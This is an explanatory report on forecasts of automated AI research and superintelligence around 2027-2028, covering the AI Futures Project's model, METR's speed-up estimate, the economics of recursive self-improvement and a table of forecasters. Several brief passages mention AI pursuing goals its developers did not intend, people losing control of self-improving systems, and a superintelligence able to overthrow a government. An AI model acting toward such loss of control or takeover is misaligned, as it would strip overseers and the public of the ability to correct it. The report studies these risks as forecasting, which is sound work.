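The AI Futures Project also clarified in its August update that all these dates apply only if labs move as fast as the technology allows. If a government order or a voluntary pause delayed the milestones, that would not show that the model was wrong. This condition already matters because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September over its alignment test results.

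### The November 2026 update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from the share of Anthropic's acceleration that METR attributed to AI, which gives a speed-up of 1.7. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that high by November. That speed-up was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although Lifland and colleagues had thought reality was trailing the scenario.

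They used several simple methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive, and then a filtered version of their full model.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
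| Extend the growing amount of uplift that each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving AI | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's simulations that match the 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 |

To illustrate the method based on research taste, suppose AI was one standard deviation below the median researcher in September 2026 and has been gaining 0.35 standard deviations a month. To become a SAR, it must reach 3.1 standard deviations above the median. That is a gain of 4.1, which would take just under a year and give a date around September 2027. If AI had already matched the median researcher in September 2026, it would need only about nine months, giving a date around June 2027.

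The straight line leaves out any further acceleration from automation, so it may give too late a date. The same is true of the methods based on labour uplift and Anthropic's automation figures. The uplift method could also give too early a date, because staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them.

The estimate of uplift per ECI point depends on how much AI was already helping a year ago. If the staff's reports are accurate, it was helping noticeably, and the method gives December 2027. If it was contributing almost nothing, nearly all the speed-up has come since, so its contribution must be growing more steeply and the date moves to July 2027.

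Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without more chips. The AI Futures Project infers that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive in 2027, because it would have to come before superintelligence. Davidson is less sure that AI can sustain this progress without more chips. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he shifted strongly towards expecting earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion.

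Five of the six methods give a date in 2027, but they agree partly because they use much of the same evidence about Anthropic. If METR overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, or if Anthropic's earlier pace was unusually slow, most of the dates would be later.

### How the filtered model reached February 2027

To get the earliest date in the table, the AI Futures Project left the full model and its inputs unchanged and kept only the simulations with an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for reaching a SAR was February 2027, three months after the update.

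The remaining simulations are unusual in that AI's research taste had typically already caught up with the median researcher's by September 2026. There is some evidence for this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. But public models did poorly on METR's tests of judgement, which are closer to researchers' everyday work. Anthropic also said in September that Opus 5.5 was far from able to substitute for its researchers, which fits poorly with a SAR five months later.

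The filter has another weakness, because it takes an uncertain measurement as exact. Suppose that 4 of every 100 simulations have a true speed-up of 1.7 and the other 96 have one of 1.2. Suppose also that METR would be five times as likely to arrive at a figure of 1.7 if that were the true value. The fast simulations should then have a combined probability of

(4 × 5) / (4 × 5 + 96 × 1) ≈ 17%.

The filter gives them 100%. If METR's method were accurate enough to make the figure 50 times as likely, they should get 68%. METR's uncertainty is closer to the first case than the second. METR said it would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3. With AI responsible for 80% of that gain, the speed-up from AI alone would be 1.24.

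When the AI Futures Project added a data point, requiring simulations to also show an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model predicted a later SAR. An increase from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but the speed-up had been growing even faster in most of the simulations that passed the first filter.

The authors concluded that a SAR was likely sometime in 2027, rather than simply adopting February as their forecast. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. This second forecast depends on more than METR's evidence because, as Tadepalli points out, faster AI research doesn't show that a SAR would soon master everything else. Both forecasts again assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

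Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that the dates should move closer but put the probability of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thought forecasters should have made a large part of this change months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their progress.

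### Which inputs matter most

When the forecasters set the AC threshold by time horizon, the date depends mainly on how quickly horizons double, what horizon an AC needs, and how far growth departs from an exponential. When they use coding uplift instead, the date depends mainly on the uplift's starting value and doubling time. This is an improvement because researchers can measure both, at least in principle.

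After the AC milestone, the most important input is how much AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Lifland raised his estimate from 2.1 to 2.3 in August because of P-Zero's work, while Halstead used 2.69 and Kokotajlo used 3. With Kokotajlo's figure, AI would need about three quarters as much progress as with Lifland's to go from the median researcher's taste to the top researcher's. The difference matters even more after that, because improving taste can keep accelerating research only if it improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

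Some changes to the forecasting model have made predicted AI progress slower. Until August, the forecasters assumed that a lab benefits immediately from a better training method. A lab has to train a new AI model before it can use the improvement, and including this step made very fast transitions to superintelligence less likely. Halstead suspected that the forecasting model still left out similar delays, so in a quarter of his simulations he made the period between an AC and TED-AI last at least six months. Lifland instead shortened this period overall, because the forecasting model also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up chip design and production.

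The structure of a model can matter as much as its inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It leaves out full automation of coding and superhuman research taste, the two features that produce the AI Futures Model's fastest results. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research was late 2032. In most of its simulations, labs still produced 300 to 3,000 times as much research by 2035. The calculation is from February 2026, well before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so its median might be earlier now.

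### Why the model underestimated the speed-up

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues tried changing the inputs and structure of their model to explain why it had given such a low probability to a speed-up of 1.7. They called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns AI that is close to automating all coding.

That is also where they made their largest change in December 2025, when they lowered their estimate of how much such AI would help. METR's result suggests that they may have lowered it too far. If so, part of the November update simply reverses that change, and some of the apparent surprise comes from an error in their model rather than from new events.

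The growth rate they used in August may be another reason. They assumed that ECI was rising by 15 points a year, about half the pace that METR estimated for Anthropic since October 2025. The two measures aren't identical, and the public trend covers more than one company, but a model that starts from such a slow pace can't easily produce Anthropic's current speed-up.

The measurement may also be wrong. Tadepalli argues that faster growth in experiment compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the 1.7 figure overstates the contribution of AI's labour, and the August forecasts were less wrong than they seemed in November.

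## Whether automated AI research would lead quickly to superintelligence

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would be extraordinarily good at one job, whereas a superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly all of them. The idea that the first would soon produce the second is older than the AI industry. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The modern version of his argument has five premises:

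1. AI takes over AI research.
2. Better software gives a lab more AI researchers, and better ones, on the chips it already has.
3. New ideas don't become so hard to find that progress slows down anyway.
4. Skill at AI research carries over to almost every other kind of mental work.
5. Nobody stops the process.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, and the forecasts that rely on it, are mainly evidence that AI is taking over AI research. The premise that better software allows more AI research is also fairly safe, since a lab that halves the computing power each automated researcher needs can run twice as many on the same chips. Most of the disagreement is about whether ideas run out, whether skill at AI research carries over to other fields, and whether anyone intervenes.

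*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. It calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. A lab could automate every research job without achieving a self-sustaining acceleration, because each discovery might be much harder than the last.

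### The condition for runaway progress

Suppose that AI does all of a lab's research and that the lab gets no new chips. Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much the lab gets out of each chip, and let E be all the research effort so far. The usual assumption is that

S = E^r.

The exponent r is the return to research. Doubling the total effort doubles software efficiency if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

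Each time S doubles, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers, so work goes twice as fast. But the next doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one did. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress runs away. If r is below 1, they get longer.

The first doubling in the table takes four months. That is nearly twice the ordinary pace, at which software efficiency triples every year and so doubles about every 7.6 months.

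| r | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Gain after one year | Gain after two years | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 | 68-fold | No finite answer | 13 months |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 8-fold | 64-fold | 40 months |
| 0.5 | 4, 8, 16, 32 | 4-fold | 7-fold | 333 years |

With r = 2, the formula reaches infinity after 13.7 months. Real labs could not match that, because they have to train each new model before using it, and no program can be infinitely efficient.

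During the first year, progress that will keep accelerating can look much like progress that will later slow down. A lab with r = 0.5 would still quadruple its software efficiency in that year, compared with the usual tripling. Acceleration can also be quite gradual. With r = 1.2, a 1,000-fold gain would take 25 months.

### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r in two ways. They first used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but so uncertain that r could easily be on either side of 1.

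The number of papers is a crude measure of effort because research in one field can help another. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which came largely from work in computer vision. If Ho and Whitfill could have counted all the outside research that helped, they might have found that total effort grew more slowly, which would make r higher.

Their other method used OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. In logarithmic terms, compute grew by 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1, which is a tripling. Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of about two thirds because it took roughly that share of research spending. Their figures give

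r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This is so close to 1 that a small error in any input could change the conclusion.

Tom Davidson's simple model, which puts superintelligence about a year away, assumes that progress keeps accelerating. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ran many simulations that also limited how efficient software could become. To estimate that limit, one of them interviewed people about how far AI could surpass the human brain's efficiency. He later conceded to a commenter that the true uncertainty was far wider than in the simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

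### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues also worked out a condition for today's labs, where people still do much of the research. Acceleration sustains itself if

r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1.

The 6.5 comes from Epoch AI's data, in which a model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points with each 2.7-fold increase in training compute. If better software has the same effect as more compute, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The researchers set r at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The condition then requires each ECI point to raise research effort by about 15%.

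With r = 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the last. If each point adds 15% to the lab's research effort, 4.5 points roughly double that effort, so the next doubling takes as long as the last. With a larger gain per point, the next doubling takes less time. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the 15% condition if switching models had made its research that much more productive.

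The actual gain was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview, which gives

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by only 48%, and the next doubling would take about 35% longer. Even 9% is probably too high, because staff tend to exaggerate their uplift and labour is only one of the inputs to research.

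But the 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing. The latest staff polls don't clearly show an increase. Reported uplift rose from about 5 in June to 12 in October, while Anthropic's models gained roughly ten points at the pace METR estimated, which again works out to 9% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper lists estimates of software progress for frontier models ranging from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The table shows what each estimate would imply if research inputs triple every year and the 6.5 stays the same.

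| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, a true gain of 9% per point would mean the acceleration already sustains itself. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the nine researchers, wrote in a companion note that their calibration was very loose. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks that might end an acceleration, and could not rule out a long and rapid one.

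### Experiments need compute

The most common objection is that automated AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run. A lab with a million automated researchers and no new chips would have a very long queue of experiments.

Ho and Whitfill estimated how much the need for compute matters by using a Cobb–Douglas function, in which extra labour always helps, but less than increasing labour and compute together. If compute has a weight of two thirds, extra labour has a third of the effect, so the return to research is also a third as large. The estimate of 0.96 falls to 0.32, and each doubling takes more than four times as long as the last. The same correction brings all their other central estimates below 1.

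But Cobb–Douglas is an assumption, and labour and compute may be easier or harder to substitute for each other than it implies. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute and the original condition, r > 1, still applies. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort however many AIs the lab runs. In that case, progress keeps accelerating only if new ideas get easier to find as old ones accumulate, which has rarely happened in any field.

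*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the labs responded by using far more of it per employee. This suggests that computing power and researchers are good substitutes, with an estimated σ of 2.58.

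But frontier models also became much larger, so each experiment at close to full scale needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same labs' spending can therefore support either side of the argument, depending on whether one counts raw compute or experiments.

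The data were also poor. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training its models. According to a later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. Assuming the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the error could badly distort the second result.

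Even if compute is a bottleneck, research might speed up a great deal before reaching it. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which a parameter ρ is zero for Cobb–Douglas and more negative when labour is a worse substitute for compute. With ρ = −0.2, which corresponds to σ = 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If labour and compute have equal weights, the ceiling is

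2^(1/|ρ|).

This gives 32 for ρ = −0.2, but only 4 for ρ = −0.5 and more than 1,000 for ρ = −0.1. At 30 times the ordinary pace, a lab would make a year's progress in 12 days, at least until ideas became harder to find. Someone who accepts the compute objection can therefore still expect a year of extremely fast progress, depending on the value of ρ, which nobody has measured well.

Better researchers can also get more from the same chips by choosing their experiments carefully and testing ideas on small models first. Labs already do this, so it would help sustain the acceleration only if AI became steadily better at it. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements pay off mainly in large training runs. If so, a lab could have excellent new methods and too few chips to benefit from them. But labs may have found such methods because they expected more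 chips every year and looked for ones that suited large runs. With a fixed supply, they might find methods that suit that supply.

Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for one experiment to finish before designing the next.

### Ideas get harder to find

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, companies have needed more and more research effort to maintain the same rate of progress. This alone doesn't refute the argument for runaway progress, because an automated lab's workforce would also grow, and r already reflects the balance between the two effects. A stronger objection is that r may change.

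AI will probably be better at improving some parts of the training process than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose total cost comes from two necessary processes. If the two cost the same at first and AI makes one of them 1,000 times as efficient, the total cost falls by only about half, because the other process hasn't changed. Progress would speed up and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip is 50% efficient, its efficiency can at most double.

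An automated lab would move its researchers to whatever was holding it back. That works only if AI is also good at the remaining problem, or soon becomes good at it. Designing a new architecture, for example, is hard for AI because a lab can only check a promising idea with an expensive training run.

The formula may also be too pessimistic, because it treats better software as providing more researchers, but not smarter ones. Ho and Whitfill note that infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have little effect on the world. A few researchers much better than any human might find ideas that a million ordinary ones would miss. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than software efficiency, which would lower r. There is very little evidence on which effect is larger.

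### Tasks without a clear measure of success

The AI Futures Project treats TED-AI, an AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work, as another milestone on the same path as a SAR. Tadepalli objects that people who expect superintelligence to take decades usually dispute the step from a SAR to TED-AI. Someone who already believed AI would stall before mastering other work has no reason to change their mind because of METR's assessment.

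Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance of TED-AI by the same date. They must then think that, if a SAR does arrive in time, there is a

0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 71%

chance that TED-AI will arrive by the end of the year too. The assessment is a good reason to raise the 70%. It can also bring the date of TED-AI forward, simply because an earlier SAR leaves more time. But it provides no evidence about how long the step from one to the other would take.

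Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating research and development is not sufficient for superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. In programming, for example, METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Scores will probably be an even poorer guide to good management or diplomacy than to good code.

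Cunningham and colleagues build this possibility into their model by separating narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for research to keep accelerating. Suppose a 1% rise in software efficiency makes further improvements come 1.2% faster, so that software progress runs away. Suppose also that each 1% rise reduces by 0.3% the benefit that broad abilities get from the next one. The total for broad abilities is then

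1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9,

which is below 1, so their growth slows even while research accelerates. The result might be an AI that solves famous problems in mathematics and designs excellent training methods but is still an unreliable manager.

The best reply is that a SAR could work on the problem directly. People learn to manage and negotiate from far less experience than today's models seem to need, so better learning methods must be possible. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from a few examples and keep learning while in use. Such a discovery would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. AI research also involves plenty of judgement, and to qualify as a SAR, a system would have to be better than people at choosing research directions as well as at tasks with automatic scoring.

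These are good reasons to think the skill would carry over eventually, but weaker reasons to expect it within months, because a lab can't easily tell whether a new method has improved a model's judgement until people have seen how some of the model's decisions turned out.

### Data from laboratories, firms and people

Some knowledge comes only from the outside world. A lab can't make a crop grow faster by thinking about it, or find out how a company's customers will respond to a new product without asking them. If a trial takes six months, a lab can complete only two in a row in a year. Running 1,000 at once would produce much more data, but none could build on another's results.

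Data may limit AI research too. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as better filtering of text and better training tasks. They also cite research suggesting the reverse, that most algorithmic improvements let a model do more with the data it has. AI can help produce some kinds of data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning, but labs can probably benefit only once from filtering old text more carefully.

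How much the wait for real-world results would delay superintelligence depends on the field. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 needed a proof checker but no laboratory, whereas medicine and management depend much more on trying things in the real world. Still, a superintelligence would only need to be much better than the best human scientists at working out what to try next, even if it hadn't cured every disease. It could read everything they had read, and it would wait no longer for results than they do.

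### Chips and power

Data centres, power plants and chip factories take years to build, so a SAR that appeared in late 2027 could do little to increase a lab's hardware by the end of 2028. Most of the chips added in that time would have to come from existing factories and go into sites already under construction.

That is why arguments for a very fast transition concentrate on software. Hardware wouldn't actually be fixed, however. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world's total AI computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year. This growth makes a large difference if r is below 1. With growing hardware, software efficiency in the simple formula eventually settles at a steady growth rate of

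growth of software = r / (1 − r) × growth of hardware,

with both rates in logarithms. For r = 0.5 the two rates are equal, so software efficiency would also grow 3.3-fold a year. An automated lab whose progress would fizzle out on fixed chips could therefore keep improving at a healthy pace for as long as it kept getting more of them.

Seven years of 3.3-fold annual growth would multiply the world's AI computing power by more than 4,000, and the money or the electricity would probably run out before then. But AI could help pay for its own expansion by earning more revenue, and it could also improve the hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that even if software progress never becomes self-accelerating, or soon levels off, AI could still set off an intelligence explosion by designing better chips and eventually automating the factories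 that make them. Progress of this kind might start more gradually and still become very fast. It would also spread power across more countries and industries than a software explosion inside one company.

### Deliberate slowing

All these calculations, like the AI Futures Project's dates, apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Yet in the article that gave their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to make a SAR pursue the goals its developers intend. If enough people agree with them, the forecast could help prevent the outcome it describes.

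The condition can make a large difference to the final probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down, and a 30% chance that somebody slows it enough to push it past that date. The overall probability is

0.7 × 0.5 = 35%.

Forecasters who leave out the condition and those who include it may therefore publish very different numbers while agreeing about the technology.

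Some delays slow AI research much more than others. A lab that shelves a release for safety reasons but keeps using the model internally can continue its own research at full speed, while pausing a training run directly delays the next model. In 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and paused its largest planned training run.

Governments and local residents can also slow the process. The US did so in June when it restricted Mythos 5. Cunningham and colleagues report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. They put cancellations over three years at $85 billion, which is small compared with what the largest technology companies plan to spend.

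Competition discourages slowing down, because a lab that pauses alone may fall behind, and a country may worry about the same thing. The case for slowing down would probably be strongest just as AI took over most research, since Anthropic warns that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. That is also when a lead would seem most valuable, so it is hard to predict what labs and governments would do.

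### What a 2028 date needs

Superintelligence by the end of 2028 would require all five premises to hold soon. AI would have to take over research by about the end of 2027, and the return to research (r) would then have to stay near or above 1 after accounting for the chip shortage. Even if an automated lab first doubled its software efficiency in only one month, r = 0.5 would give a 13-fold gain in a year, equal to little more than two years of ordinary software progress. With r = 1, the gain would be about 4,000-fold, or more than seven years of ordinary progress.

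The new abilities would also have to spread beyond AI research within months, using mostly existing data, and companies and governments would have to avoid imposing a long delay. A six-month pause would use up half the time between a SAR at the end of 2027 and the end of 2028.

| Premise | Superintelligence by the end of 2028 | Superintelligence by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | By about the end of 2027 | By the early 2030s |
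| Better software supplies more and better AI researchers | Essential, since few extra chips could arrive in time | Useful, but new chips could supply many of them |
| Ideas don't become too hard to find | r near 1 or above for at least a year | r could be well below 1 if hardware kept growing |
| Skill carries over to other work | Within months | Over several years, with time to collect data |
| Nobody stops the process | No long pause | No permanent halt; a pause of a year or two might not matter |

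Superintelligence could therefore arrive by 2035 without runaway progress on fixed hardware, a rapid jump from research to other skills, or an uninterrupted race. AI would still have to do most of the research eventually and learn the kinds of work that have no clear score. In Kwa's simpler model at METR, AI research becomes 99% automated in about 2032, which would leave roughly three years to get from automated research to superintelligence, compared with about one year for the 2028 date.

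## Who expects superintelligence around 2028, and how past forecasts have fared

Few people have publicly forecast superintelligence for 2028. Many forecasts in news stories about that date are about AGI or automated AI research. The table lists the main forecasts as of early December 2026, with each forecaster's stake in the subject.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date and probability | When said | About | Stake |
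|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | "Early versions of true superintelligence" | Perhaps a couple of years away; no probability | February 2026 | ASI | Runs OpenAI |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028; a goal | October 2025, repeated since | AI research only | Preparing to sell shares |
| Dario Amodei | Powerful AI | Likely in a year or two if scaling laws hold | June 2026 | AGI | Runs Anthropic |
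| Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years | October 2026 | AGI | Co-founded DeepMind |
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | Before 2028; 65% | November 2026 | AGI | Co-founded DeepMind |
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | January 2026 | Between AGI and ASI | Runs SpaceX, which owns xAI |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Within a year; 1 in 3 if nobody slows down | November 2026 | ASI | Sits on OpenAI's board |
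| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029; over 50% | November 2026 | ASI | Reputation rests on *AI 2027* |
| Ege Erdil | The same | Before 2029; about 20% | November 2026 | ASI | Co-founded a start-up that sells training tasks to labs |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | November 2026 | TED-AI, just short of ASI | Hosts a podcast about AI |
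| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | By 2027; 25% | 2026 | AGI | Co-wrote *AI 2027* |

### What OpenAI has said about 2028

The March 2028 target dates from a livestream on 28 October 2025. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that Altman, asked when AGI would happen, replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded". He said OpenAI's goal was to have "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 and to define what that meant, rather than find a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone. He added that the company "may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

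OpenAI's 2028 date is for a "legitimate AI researcher", not superintelligence. Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that superintelligence might be less than a decade away, which would mean before 2035.

OpenAI has since described the goal more modestly. In June it said AI might be doing a considerable part of its research, alongside its staff, by March 2028, according to 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), a Chinese news article. In September OpenAI described an AI researcher that works under human supervision, and said it had made strong progress towards building one. Such a system could fall well short of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

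At a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, Altman said that "we may be only a couple of years away" from early versions of superintelligence, according to The Tribune. If so, he said, data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028 than exists outside them. *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (Deepali, 2026) reports that he also called such timelines uncertain. The headline combines his two claims. He gave the end of 2028 as a date for total capacity, and many copies of a fairly ordinary model could add up to an enormous capacity without any of them being superintelligent.

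Altman also sets a low bar for calling something superintelligence. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a 2025 interview with a German newspaper in which he said it would soon be plausible for AI to make scientific discoveries that people couldn't make on their own, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence to him. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 arguably meet this standard already, but they fall far short of the AI Futures Project's definition of an ASI.

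His statements about the "singularity", the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow, are no easier to turn into a dated forecast. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) appeared in July. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as saying on a podcast in December that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". There is no agreed threshold for the singularity, so neither statement can be proved wrong. On the same podcast, Altman called for limits on recursive self-improvement. Such limits could delay superintelligence if governments adopted them.

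Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that 2026 would likely bring systems that can "figure out novel insights", and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. The first forecast was right, and the second is still open.

### Other company leaders

Amodei's dates have moved back slightly. In March 2025, Anthropic expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) described powerful AI as likely if scaling laws continued for "only a year or two longer", which points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Scaling laws are the observed regularities by which models improve as computing power grows. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) quotes a vaguer forecast from September that AI's capabilities would be "quite scary" within six months to a year.

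The DeepMind founders Hassabis and Legg have made forecasts about AGI rather than superintelligence. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports Hassabis's estimate of two to three years, or late 2028 to 2029. He has proposed a demanding test, in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports a forecast for a much easier milestone, a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people can do. Legg could be right about 2028 and superintelligence could still be many years away, because his scale places full AGI between Minimal AGI and superintelligence.

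Musk has the weakest record of the five. In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025, and smarter than all of humanity combined by 2029. At Davos in January 2026, he pushed each forecast back by one to two years, the first to the end of 2026 or 2027 and the second to 2030 or 2031.

All of these people gain if investors believe that enormous progress is near. 新智元 points out that OpenAI published its June plan on the day it confidentially filed draft papers for a share listing. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within days of their debut, so its executives also have a reason to encourage investors. We should therefore expect company leaders to give dates that are too early, and we can use their past forecasts to estimate by how much.

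### Forecasters outside the companies

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate held in late November, includes both an early and a late forecast. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil, who is known for long timelines, gives a median of 2040 for full automation, though he expects AI in 2027 to beat any video game on the Steam store and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He also gives a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Both men agreed that the difference between 20% and somewhat over 50% was not huge.

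Erdil's two numbers can fit together if the yearly chance drops after 2028. If we treat the milestones as roughly the same, a 20% chance over the next 25 months is about 10% a year, and reaching 50% by mid-2040 then takes only about 4% a year from 2029 on. He might expect such a drop if he thought automated research would either set off an intelligence explosion soon or run into obstacles that took a long time to overcome.

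Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, gives the most alarming forecast in the table. He puts the chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at 1 in 3, if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. The forecast doesn't seem to serve the company, because he also wants labs to pause further work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

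Alexander's forecasts show how much the probability can fall between AGI and superintelligence. On Astral Codex Ten he gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* he estimates the gap between that and AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He thinks there is a 25% chance that the gap will last less than a year, a 50% chance that it will last less than four years, and a 75% chance that it will last less than ten. If the two estimates are independent, the chance of an AGI by the end of 2027 followed by superhuman AI within a year is

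0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 6%.

The total for 2028 would be somewhat higher, because AGI could arrive well before the end of 2027 or early in 2028. It would still be far below Kokotajlo's figure, although the two men wrote *AI 2027* together.

Mowshowitz is between them, putting the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if labs did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

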